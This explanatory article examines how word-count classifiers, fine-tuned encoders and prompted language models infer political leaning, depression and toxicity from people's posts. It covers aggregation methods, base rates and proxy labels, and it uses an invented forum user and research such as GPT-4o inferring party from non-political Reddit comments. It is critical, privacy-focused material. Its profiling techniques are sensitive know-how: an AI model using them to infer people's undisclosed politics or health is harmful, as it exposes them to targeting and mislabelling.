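# Inferring political leaning, health conditions and toxicity from online text: how classifiers do it and what it means for privacy

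## What content classifiers infer from posts, and why that affects privacy

A content classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a label or score, such as "toxic, 0.87". Websites use classifiers to sort comments, and researchers use them to study more posts than they could read themselves. Word choice tends to vary with a person's politics, health and manners, so classifiers can also be used to make claims about the writer. These claims affect privacy when they concern something the writer did not choose to disclose, and even false claims can have this effect.

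An invented example shows how little it takes. Dana, an American, writes under a pseudonym on a public forum. Over one winter Dana posts the following:

- The charger at work is broken again.
- Is 20,000 miles normal for a set of tires on a Rivian?
- Got the Taylor Swift tickets!!
- My landlord prints out his emails. Total boomer.
- Stomach is off and my head hurts. Skipping the gym.
- Awake at four again, watching baking shows.
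- Cried at a dog food commercial.
- Does lentil soup freeze well?
- I swear I will murder this damn printer.
- My nephew is seven today. How?

A reader would form an impression of Dana even though Dana names no party or illness and attacks nobody. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* that Democrats on Reddit used the words "Rivian" and "Taylor Swift" far more than Republicans did, so a guess about Dana's vote would lean Democratic. The stomach, the headache and the tears might suggest depression. Merchant, Asch and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, compared the Facebook posts of 999 consenting patients with their medical records, and the word clusters they found most associated with depression included "stomach, head, hurt" and "pain, crying, tears". A program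 that scores one sentence at a time might well rate the printer post as hostile.

All three guesses could be wrong. Dana may have bought the tickets for a niece and caught a stomach bug from a nephew. Merchant and colleagues warn that a person who mentions such topics is only more likely to have the condition, not certain to have it.

### From a score to a claim about a person

A classifier's output for a single post is a text-level score. The best-known source of such scores is Perspective API, a free service that returns a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity and separate scores for attributes such as insult, profanity and threat. Google's Jigsaw unit launched it in 2017 and will switch it off after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

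It is safer to treat toxicity scores like Perspective's as a ranking, in which 0.8 is worse than 0.6, than as a percentage. Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, explains a score of 0.8 as eight readers in ten finding the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a test set in which half the comments were toxic, a mix found on no real forum, and the resulting score measures neither how many readers would find a comment toxic nor how severe it is.

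A user-level prediction is a claim about a person, made by combining the scores of many of their texts. In practice, the boundary between text-level and user-level predictions is less clear. For their Reddit data, Lee and colleagues combined all the comments a user had left in one forum and treated them as one text, because most single comments had five words or fewer.

Security researchers call working out a trait that a person did not state attribute inference. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) distinguishes it from two other attacks on privacy: membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in a model's training data, and data extraction, which recovers training text word for word. Those two attacks affect only people whose data went into the model, but attribute inference works on any text that someone pastes in, so keeping posts out of training data would not protect Dana from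 it.

Profiling is the legal term for much the same activity. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?* that profiling covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. The statutory examples of these aspects include health, interests and behaviour.

### Disclosed, inferred and stored traits

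If Dana had written "I voted for the Democrats", Dana's political leaning would be a disclosed trait, because Dana would have chosen the words and the audience and would know what readers had learned. If a program instead reads the posts about tires and tickets and returns "Democrat, 0.7", the leaning is an inferred trait. If a company then writes "Democrat" into Dana's row of a customer database, that entry is a stored label. The label can remain after Dana deletes every post. The company can also sell it to a buyer who sees neither the posts nor the 0.7, so a weak guess looks to the buyer like a recorded fact.

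*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) distinguishes the data that a service records from the information that someone can statistically predict from them, but public debate often conflates the two. A table in the OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* rates people's awareness as high for data they provide, including social network posts, and low for data others infer, such as a fraud score or a calculated risk of disease. Someone who knowingly writes a post may therefore have no reason to suspect that it has been used to label them, and they cannot contest a label they do not know about.

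The core of the privacy complaint is that people can agree to share a fact without agreeing to what others infer from it. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, gives the example of the American retailer Target, which used purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins to identify pregnant customers. The shoppers thought they were revealing only what they had bought, so any consent they gave could hardly have covered the conclusion that they were pregnant. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, reaches a similar point through Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which people share it. A patient tells a doctor things that would be out of place in an employer's file. Similarly, forum users expect other members to read a remark about tires, but don't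 expect a stranger to use it to infer how they vote.

Dana's posts were public, and an attentive neighbour could to some extent have made the same guesses. When Lee and colleagues asked five people to guess the party of Reddit users from samples of their comments, the guesses were usually correct. But attentive neighbours are few and slow. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) estimated that language models could infer personal attributes at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and 240 times as fast. This makes it practical to profile everyone on a forum, including people no neighbour would have taken an interest in.

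### One classifier, many purposes

A classifier maps text to a number, and its operator decides what that number is used for. The operator chooses which texts to score, where to set the cut-off, and whether to keep the score with the comment or add it to a file about the commenter.

Publishers and researchers have used Perspective for many purposes. Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 research papers by how they used it: 83 tested it against other detectors, 50 measured the tone of online discussion, 29 cleaned training data for language models and 61 evaluated what language models wrote. The tool and its errors were much the same in every case, and those errors affected both moderation decisions and scientific findings.

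Inferences about people can just as easily be reused for other purposes. Merchant and colleagues hoped that patients who opted in might get early warning of illness from their own posts, but also noted that companies had already tested social media risk profiles for pricing car insurance. Lee and colleagues proposed using their method to trace how pop music becomes politically charged, and warned that it would work equally well for targeting individuals with political messages. A signal of low mood could likewise prompt an offer of help or an advertisement. Judging whether a given classifier is acceptable therefore requires knowing who will hold the results and what they will do with them.

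### Two facts and a judgement

Political leaning, health and toxicity differ in what makes a classifier's answer correct. If a classifier infers from Dana's posts that Dana has depression, a clinician could examine Dana and determine whether that is true, regardless of how anyone reads the posts. An inference about Dana's politics can be checked more loosely, against a vote or party registration. The law in many places gives extra protection to both health and political information.

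Neither political leaning nor a health condition is perfectly clear-cut. In *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a review of 327 studies, Hinds and Joinson (2018) point out that political views vary in strength and shift over time, while most researchers had sorted them into two, three or four categories. A medical record shows only what a doctor has diagnosed. Still, both are facts about a person that exist outside the text, so a classifier's inference about them can be wrong.

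Toxicity cannot be checked against a fact of this kind. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation, which depends on who is taking part. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85 percent of the comments they rated. Even when they all found a comment toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for instance, a threat or an insult. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments drive readers away, since in one experiment people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. If a moderator tells Dana that the printer post was toxic, Dana has no document to refute it and can only argue that the definition is bad or does not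 fit the case.

Drawing conclusions about a person from their posts is also less straightforward for toxicity than for political leaning. Several posts may together be evidence of a single fact, such as how the person voted. Rude posts are separate pieces of conduct, so calling someone who wrote ten of them "a toxic user" adds a claim about character that no single score contains.

### How researchers measure quality

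Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 users for a trait that 100 of them have. The counts below are invented.

| | Has the trait | Lacks the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of people with the trait whom the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90 percent. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the trait, and it can be low even when the other two are high. Here it is 80 of 170, or 47 percent, so more than half of the people flagged do not have the trait. At the same sensitivity and specificity, precision is lower for rarer traits.

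The classifier's accuracy, the share of all 1,000 users it labels correctly, is 89 percent. That figure is nearly useless here, because a program that flagged nobody would score 90 percent.

F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

For the counts in the table, the F1 for having the trait is 0.59. Many authors instead report macro F1, which averages the F1 for having the trait with the F1 for lacking it. Macro F1 is 0.76 on the same counts, which makes the same classifier look much better. Random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.5 when the two groups are the same size, as Democrats and Republicans nearly were in Lee and colleagues' data.

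All these figures depend on the cut-off score above which the operator flags someone, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the trait than to a randomly chosen person who lacks it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

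Convention determines how high an AUC must be to count as good. Merchant and colleagues called 0.65 strong because body-mass index, an accepted risk marker, predicted diabetes among their patients with an AUC of only 0.64. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites 0.70 as the threshold for merely "sufficient" discrimination. The lower standard suits a search for risk factors, but even 0.70 is lenient for deciding anything about an individual.

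### From Facebook Likes to prompts

The study that brought attribute inference to wide attention used Facebook Likes rather than posts. Users click Like to endorse a band, a brand or a page, and at the time these Likes were public by default. Kosinski and colleagues studied 58,466 American volunteers who had installed a Facebook application called myPersonality, taken its psychological tests and shared their profiles. The volunteers had about 170 Likes each.

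The method was simple even then. The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering 1 if the user had clicked that Like and 0 if not. They used singular-value decomposition, which condenses columns that tend to go together, to reduce the table to 100 numbers per user. They then made predictions from those numbers with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and checked them on users held back from the fitting.

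The model's AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing African Americans from white Americans, 0.88 for gay from heterosexual men, and 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans. It was between 0.65 and 0.73 for relationship status and the use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes, and 0.60 for whether a user's parents had separated. Few of these predictions relied on users openly declaring the trait. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model used weaker but more common signals, such as a Like for Britney Spears. A Like for curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though there was no apparent reason for the link.

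The political result, an AUC of 0.85, means that when the model was given one Democrat and one Republican, it ranked them correctly in 85 percent of cases. Readers have often misunderstood this figure. Solove, for example, presents it as inferring party affiliation correctly 85 percent of the time, an easy mistake to make from the article's own abstract. Labelling people one by one is harder. If the scores in both parties followed bell curves of equal width and the parties were equally large, the model would label about 77 percent of individuals correctly. The volunteers were young, 26 on average, and political views were available for only 9,752 of them, of whom 65 percent were liberal.

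By October 2018, Hinds and Joinson had counted 33 studies that predicted political orientation from digital traces and nine that predicted health, and the Cambridge Analytica affair had brought the subject to public attention. Nearly all this work was limited in practice by the need to first collect data on thousands of people whose traits were already known, and then train a model on it.

Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and respond to plain-language instructions, removed that limit. Staab and colleagues gave nine of them real Reddit users' comments and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and location. One comment complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 named Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. This figure counts single correct answers,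 so it measures something different from the 85 percent in the Likes study. The researchers determined the correct answers themselves by reading the same profiles with some extra clues, so the figure measures how often the model agreed with careful human readers. Politics and health were not among the eight attributes.

Large language models are only modestly more accurate than older classifiers at inferring political leaning from single texts. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.647 on arguments from the website Debate.org, against 0.612 for the best conventional classifier, though its lead grew when the researchers combined many texts by the same person. The larger change is that people can now make these inferences with a written instruction, without a training set or a specialist. Older methods also still work. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), simple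 classifiers often beat naive guessing at traits such as gender and country of origin from Reddit comments, though results varied considerably between forums.

Recent work infers attributes from a user's whole account. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) defines the task as building a profile from everything a user has made public, including pictures, with the help of web and map searches. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that identifies the posts behind each guess. It correctly inferred 86.7 percent of the attributes in a collection of synthetic profiles, and its success rate fell much further when the researchers deleted the posts it had cited than when they deleted the same number at random. For Dana, such a system might return a political party along with the posts about the Rivian and the concert tickets.

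## From the words of a post to a claim about a person

Dana's post "I swear I will murder this damn printer" is a good test of a toxicity classifier because it uses violent words to say something harmless. A program can score the post by counting its words, by running it through a language model further trained on labelled examples, or by asking a large language model about it in plain English. These methods differ in how much of the sentence they take into account and in what the builder must supply. The weights and scores below for Dana's posts are invented.

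### Counting words

The oldest method ignores word order. The program counts the words in a text, usually giving rare words more importance than common ones, and multiplies each count by a weight. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, set out a widely used version, logistic regression, in two steps:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

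Each x is the count of one word and each w is that word's weight. The constant b, called the bias, sets the score of a text with no informative words. The second step converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the bias is −2.5 and the weights are 2.0 for "murder", 1.2 for "damn", 0.5 for "swear", −0.4 for "printer" and zero for the other words. Then z is 0.8 and p is 0.69, so at the usual cut-off of 0.5 the program labels the post toxic. The word "printer" lowers the score a little, but the formula does not connect it to "murder", and shuffling the words would not change the score.

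The training program learns the weights from labelled examples. All weights start at zero, which gives every text a score of 0.5. The program takes one example at a time and shifts the weights of the words in it in proportion to the error. If the first example has the label "toxic" and the step size is 0.1, every word that occurs once in it gains 0.05, whether the word is "murder" or "printer". The two weights separate only after "printer" has appeared in enough harmless posts. This method needs many labelled texts, but it runs on an ordinary laptop, and anyone who has the labels can use it.

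### Fine-tuning a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind modern language models. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) describes how one family of transformers, called encoders, classifies text. An encoder processes a whole passage at once and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage. A small classification layer then turns the embedding into a score, much as logistic regression does with word counts. Because the embedding depends on how the words combine, "murder this printer" and "murder this man" produce different embeddings.

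Developers usually download an encoder already trained on general English and fine-tune it, rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on their own labelled examples. If those examples include enough harmless complaints about appliances, the printer post might now score 0.1.

The number of labels required varies widely by task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, compared a fine-tuned encoder with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from options the user lists and needs no training examples. On hate speech, the encoder overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labelled examples. It needed 2,500 to 5,000 on one collection of user requests sorted by purpose, and on another it never clearly overtook Jev. Fine-tuning also requires training code and a graphics processor, which companies, university groups and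 determined hobbyists can obtain.

Fitting logistic regression to the embeddings of an unchanged encoder takes less computation than retraining the encoder. *Hidden Signals in Language* used this method on more than a million Reddit comments. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment in which the method, trained on 189 examples, beat every large language model that worked from instructions alone.

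Classifiers that take context into account do not always perform better than those that only count words. *MindSET* (Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues, 2025) compared word counts with fine-tuned encoders at telling Reddit users who had reported a mental health diagnosis from similar users who had not. Word counts scored higher for all six conditions with results for both methods, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.83 for depression. This may be because the word-count classifier could use more of each person's writing. The average user with depression had written about 18,000 words, and the word-count classifier could use all of them, whereas the settings listed in the paper limit the encoder to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

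### Instructing a large language model

With a large language model, the builder needs neither labelled examples nor special skills. They might paste in the printer post and write, "Is this comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable? Answer yes or no, and rate your confidence from 1 to 5." Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The answer would probably be no, because such models train on text that includes many examples of people threatening their printers.

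The instruction can be as long and specific as the user likes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an openly available model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, then returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating. With a general-purpose model, someone could just as easily replace the rule with a question about how the writer votes, as Lee and colleagues essentially did.

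Such a classifier is cheap to run. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) reports that a model of Jev's type classified 1,000 texts for a median of five US cents. At that price, scoring Dana's ten posts would cost a twentieth of a cent.

An encoder always returns one of its classes, but a language model can produce an answer that fits none of them. Lee and colleagues got correctly formatted answers from GPT-4o for 96 to 97 percent of texts, but a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, came close only after they showed it examples of the format. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a policy. The builder of a zero-shot classifier also still needs labels to measure its accuracy, though not to make it.

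The differences in accuracy can be small. On Reddit posts about anxiety, Huynh and Pham measured an F1 of 0.846 for a leading commercial model given an instruction and 0.831 for a fine-tuned encoder small enough for an organisation to run itself. The choice may depend less on accuracy than on whether labels are available and whether the organisation can send the posts to an outside provider.

### Adding up weak evidence

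A single post usually says little about its author. Dana's question about Rivian tires might be one and a half times as likely to come from a Democrat as from a Republican. Bayes' rule tells us how to combine many such hints, and it becomes simple addition when we write it in log-odds. The odds of a trait with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the posts are independent pieces of evidence, then

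log-odds after all posts = prior log-odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

LRᵢ = P(post i | trait) / P(post i | no trait)

The prior log-odds are the starting estimate, based on how common the trait is. Each likelihood ratio LR is the probability that someone with the trait would write a given post, divided by the probability that someone without it would. *Inferring User Political Preferences from Streaming Communications* (Volkova, Coppersmith and Van Durme, 2014) applied this rule to Twitter users, starting from even odds between the two American parties and updating the estimate with every tweet.

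If the prior odds are even, the log-odds start at zero. A post that favours "Democrat" by 1.5 to 1 adds 0.405, and a post that favours "Republican" by the same ratio subtracts 0.405. If seven of Dana's posts favour "Democrat" and four favour "Republican", the total is about 1.22, which corresponds to a 77 percent probability of "Democrat".

For an uncommon trait, the total starts well below zero. If 8 percent of users have depression, the prior log-odds are −2.44. With evidence of the same strength, a user would need seven more posts pointing towards depression than away from it before depression became more likely than not.

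The z in logistic regression is a log-odds that includes the prior from the training data. A builder who wants to combine posts by adding their z values has to subtract that prior from each one first. Otherwise, adding fifty scores would count the prior fifty times.

### Majority votes and repeated mistakes

A simpler method is to label each post separately and take the most common label. *Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022) did this for Polish Twitter users, with up to 15 tweets each. Suppose each label is correct with probability p, the errors are independent and the number of posts n is odd. The probability that the majority is correct is then

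P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of n. Take three posts and p = 0.6. All three labels are correct with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is correct 64.8 percent of the time. Longer histories help much more, as the middle column of this table shows.

| Posts per author | Correct if errors are independent | Correct if the program usually mislabels a quarter of authors |
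|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 51 | 93% | 75% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

Real posts by one author are not independent, because they share the author's interests, habits and circumstances. If Dana is a Republican who drives a Rivian, every post about its tires and chargers points a classifier toward the wrong party, so fifty such posts are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

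The right-hand column shows the effect of this, assuming that the program labels 70 percent of posts correctly for three-quarters of authors but only 30 percent for the rest, who write like members of the other party. Average accuracy per post is still 60 percent. As posts accumulate, the votes become more lopsided for every author, including the quarter whose majority is wrong, so the share of authors classified correctly levels off at 75 percent.

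Volkova and colleagues assumed that posts are independent and suggested that later models drop this assumption. It is especially harmful when log-odds are summed, because counting related posts as separate evidence pushes probabilities close to 0 or 1 without justification. Studies of real accounts find that additional posts eventually stop improving predictions. In *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), performance was roughly flat for users with 100 tweets or more.

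### Weighting by confidence

A plain vote counts every post equally, although a question about freezing lentil soup reveals almost nothing about the writer's politics and a post about abortion may reveal a lot. Lee and colleagues therefore asked their models to rate their confidence in each label from 1 to 5. The ratings indicated how reliable the labels were. For GPT-4o, macro F1 was about 0.5, no better than guessing, for texts with the lowest rating and above 0.8 for texts with the highest.

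Lee and colleagues used the ratings in two ways. One was a weighted average, in which a label with confidence 4 counts four times as much as one with confidence 1. The other was a vote among only the texts that received the model's highest rating for that user. Suppose a model labels three of Dana's posts Republican with confidence 1 and two Democrat with confidence 4. A plain vote labels Dana a Republican by three to two, while the weighted average labels Dana a Democrat by eight to three. The vote among top-rated posts also gives "Democrat". In one test on Reddit users, plain voting raised GPT-4o's macro F1 from 0.626 to 0.731, and weighting raised it to 0.827.

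Weighting works because it approximates the log-odds sum, in which strong evidence adds a lot and a post that either side was equally likely to write adds nothing. However, a label with confidence 1 still gets a fifth of the weight of a label with confidence 5, even if it is no better than a guess and should get none. Weighting also does not correct repeated mistakes, since a model can assign high confidence to wrong labels for every post on the same subject.

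### Rare traits and false flags

Precision drops sharply when few people have the trait. Suppose 8 percent of 10,000 users have depression, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 80 percent. It flags 560 of the 800 users with depression. It also flags 20 percent of the 9,200 users without depression, which is 1,840 people. Of the 2,400 people flagged, 560 have depression, so the precision is 23 percent.

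Even a far better classifier can get a larger share of its flags wrong when the trait is rarer. Suppose a condition affects one person in 1,000, and a classifier detects it with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. Among 100,000 users, it flags 90 of the 100 people who have the condition and 999 of the 99,900 who do not, so only about 8 percent of the people it flags have the condition.

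The log-odds rule explains both results. A flag is one more piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 3.5 in the first example and 90 in the second. A ratio of 90 is strong evidence, but the prior odds were 1 to 999, so a flagged person's odds are still only 90 to 999.

Published results often hide this problem because researchers test their classifiers on groups of equal size with and without the trait. In Mankarious and colleagues' balanced test, the word-count classifier for depression had a precision of 88 percent and a recall of 83 percent, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 11 percent of the comparison group. If it had the same error rates on a platform where 8 percent of users had depression, about 39 percent of its flags would be correct, and its F1 would fall from 0.86 to 0.53.

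### Thresholds and calibration

An operator who wants fewer false flags can raise the cut-off score, or threshold. In the example with 800 depressed users among 10,000, a higher threshold might cut sensitivity to 40 percent and raise specificity to 97 percent. The program would then flag 596 people, and 54 percent of the flags would be right, but it would miss 480 of the 800 depressed users. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to the people flagged. A leaflet about counselling does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, but a note in their personnel file might do more.

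An operator needs to know what the scores mean to choose a sensible threshold. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 have the trait. Calibration on one population doesn't carry over to another with a different base rate. For example, if a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the people have depression, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 in that set. If only 8 percent of the operator's users have depression, the operator must multiply those odds by 8/92, which gives a probability of 17 percent. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to a test set in which half the comments were toxic, so the scores would need at least this correction before anyone could treat them as percentages.

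Base rates can also shift after an operator has chosen a threshold. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank that passes customers' messages to a human when its classifier is less than 90 percent confident. The bank sets this rule when one message in ten is a complaint, and then an outage raises the share to four in ten. To measure the effect of such shifts, they resampled labelled datasets to change the mix of classes without changing the texts.

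For Jev and two similar models, the shifts mattered less than the errors already present. On a hate speech dataset, Jev's confidence and its accuracy differed by an average of 28 percentage points before any shift. Estimating the new mix from unlabelled texts removed only about 2 points of error, while recalibrating on labelled examples removed much more. Operators therefore need labelled data to get trustworthy probabilities, even if they chose a model that needs no training.

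### Proxy labels

All these calculations assume that researchers know who really has the trait. They seldom have voting records or medical examinations for thousands of forum users, so they use stand-ins called proxy labels. Lee and colleagues labelled Reddit users by the partisan forum where their comments were well received. Volkova and colleagues labelled one group of Twitter users as Democrats for following both Barack Obama and Joe Biden in 2012 and neither Republican candidate. Mankarious and colleagues searched for statements such as "I was officially diagnosed with depression by my doctor".

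A proxy can be wrong about individuals, and an ordinary test will not reveal it. If one label in ten is false, a classifier that reproduces every label scores 100 percent but misdescribes one person in ten. Lee and colleagues tried to validate their proxy with a guessing test, in which the majority verdict of five readers, all from the research team, matched the forum for 92 percent of 50 comments. This is good evidence that the comments sound partisan, but it doesn't establish how their writers vote.

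Proxies also tend to select unusual people. Someone who follows a party's whole presidential ticket probably talks about politics more than most voters do, and people who announce a diagnosis online may differ from patients who don't. Separating two such groups is easier for a classifier than separating ordinary users.

Another danger is that the text can contain keywords that give away the proxy label. Huynh and Pham used a dataset that labels Reddit posts by forum, and 69.3 percent of the posts with the anxiety label contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When they deleted the names of conditions from the posts, F1 for anxiety fell by 8.6 to 25.4 points, depending on the model. It fell least for a commercial model working from an instruction and most for a language model fine-tuned on the forum labels, which suggests that fine-tuning had made the model rely on the keyword. Such a model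 would be least useful for people who have not yet named their condition, who are the people an early-warning system most needs to find.

### New platforms, periods and groups

Classifiers usually lose accuracy on people unlike those in their training data. *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) concluded that published accuracies were nearly 30 percent higher than could be expected for general Twitter users, because of how researchers had collected their test users. In data from Volkova and colleagues, a word-count model using 200 tweets per person correctly classified 72 percent of users who followed one party's candidates, but only 57 percent of a less politically active group who had stated their party in their profiles. The second group was also smaller, so part of the gap may be due to less training data.

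Applying a classifier to new users can change either the prior or the likelihood ratios in the log-odds formula. An operator who knows the new base rate can correct the prior with one multiplication, as in the depression example. Changed likelihood ratios are harder to fix, because the same words are now stronger or weaker evidence than before. "My head hurts" may hint at depression on Facebook, but it is very weak evidence of it on a forum for people with migraine.

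Time has the same effect. The Debate.org arguments that Lee and colleagues used end in 2018, so a word-count classifier trained on them would have little or no weight for "Rivian", whose first cars reached customers in 2021. It would also miss the partisan associations that other brands and singers have picked up since 2018.

Accuracy can also differ between groups at the same point in time. *Hidden Signals in Language* found introversion harder to predict on a forum for teenagers, who wrote short replies full of slang, than on a forum about Donald Trump, where comments were longer and more argumentative. An overall accuracy figure for both forums would overstate how well the classifier worked on the teenagers.

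Large language models cope better with some of these changes. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), the leading zero-shot models clearly beat an encoder fine-tuned on a different dataset and came close to encoders fine-tuned on the same one. Someone with no labels from the target platform may therefore do better by prompting a language model than by using a classifier trained on other data. But language models also learn from texts of particular periods and populations, and Lee and colleagues point out that the developers of the models they tested do not disclose which. Measuring a model's accuracy in a new setting requires labelled examples from that setting, so someone who prompts a model because they have no labels cannot check how accurate it is.

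## Inferring political leaning

A person's stated political opinions, choice of words, followed accounts, and remarks about brands and celebrities are all clues to how they vote. Stated opinions are the strongest evidence, but many people never post any, so a program that doesn't need them can profile far more people.

### Opinions, vocabulary, followed accounts and culture

To use an explicit opinion, a program has to work out which side the writer is on, and the topic alone does not settle that. Lee and colleagues measured how evenly supporters of the two American parties used each word, with the ratio

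f = p(Republican) / (p(Republican) + p(Democrat))

where each p is the word's share of everything that the party's supporters wrote. If a word made up 10 of every million words by Republicans and 30 of every million by Democrats, f would be 0.25. A word that only Republicans used would have an f of 1. On the debating website Debate.org, both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so a program that merely counted those words would learn almost nothing. GPT-4o was nevertheless unusually confident about texts that contained them, presumably because the surrounding sentences gave away the writer's position.

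Other expressions point to one party whatever the context. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths collected the hashtags of American governors and members of Congress in 2012. They called a hashtag discriminative if one party had used it at least 75 more times than the other. A program can find these hashtags with a simple list, but the list can't classify people who never use them.

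People also tend to follow accounts they agree with, so a list of followed politicians and news outlets can reveal the leaning of someone who never posts. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this helps language models by creating 48 fictional accounts on X. Half of them each followed 25 well-known accounts, including news outlets and commentators that matched the fictional owner's politics. OpenAI's models generally guessed the owners' traits better when the accounts followed others. But X had suspended 21 of the accounts, and too few remained for the differences to be statistically significant.

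Cultural references are the least obvious signal, because few people choose a car or a singer to show their political leaning. In Lee and colleagues' Reddit data, GPT-4o's confidence was highest for texts containing words such as "Tesla" in car forums, "boomer" in entertainment forums and "Taylor Swift" in music forums. Its confidence was low for texts containing the word "car". These figures are averages over whole texts, so they do not prove that the word caused the confidence. A user who mentions Taylor Swift may also attack a senator in another comment, and that comment may be what reveals their leaning.

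### What non-political writing reveals

Lee and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether a language model can infer a person's political party from writing that is not about politics. The first of their two groups was 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated a party on their profiles (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats). These users had argued for or against propositions in 23 categories, such as politics, religion and music. The researchers treated everything a user wrote in one debate as a single text, which gave them 22,265 texts.

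Reddit profiles do not state a party, so the researchers used two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They collected the comments on each forum's 1,000 most popular posts of the month and excluded users whose comments averaged a negative score. They then drew 1,000 users at random from each forum and labelled them Republican or Democrat by forum. Removing very short and very long comments left 1,992 users.

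For each of these users, the researchers gathered up to 100 recent comments from Reddit forums other than the two that had supplied the labels. GPT-4o sorted these other forums into Debate.org's 23 categories based on their descriptions. Every forum outside the politics category counted as non-political.

The researchers gave the texts to GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and asked whether the writer's views were closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party. For single texts on all subjects, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.624 on Reddit, almost as high as on Debate.org. Llama scored 0.619 on Debate.org but only 0.534 on Reddit, little better than guessing.

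They then combined each user's texts by the three kinds of voting described earlier: plain, weighted by confidence, and limited to the texts the model rated highest. Voting among the top-rated texts gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model, website and type of text. GPT-4o's macro F1 scores were as follows:

| What GPT-4o used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
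| A user's non-political texts, weighted by confidence | 0.682 | 0.772 |
| A user's top-rated non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's top-rated texts about politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

GPT-4o assigned about four in five Reddit users to the right party without using anything they had written in a political forum (its F1 was 0.799, and the two groups were almost equal in size). Combining texts helped more on Reddit than on Debate.org, perhaps because Reddit users had an average of 23 texts each and Debate.org users had about six.

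Political leaning was much easier to infer from texts on some subjects than on others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.742 for texts about religion, nearly as high as for politics, and about 0.69 for health. It was lower for sports, music, fashion and films. The two models did well on largely the same subjects, so the differences probably come from the subjects rather than from one model.

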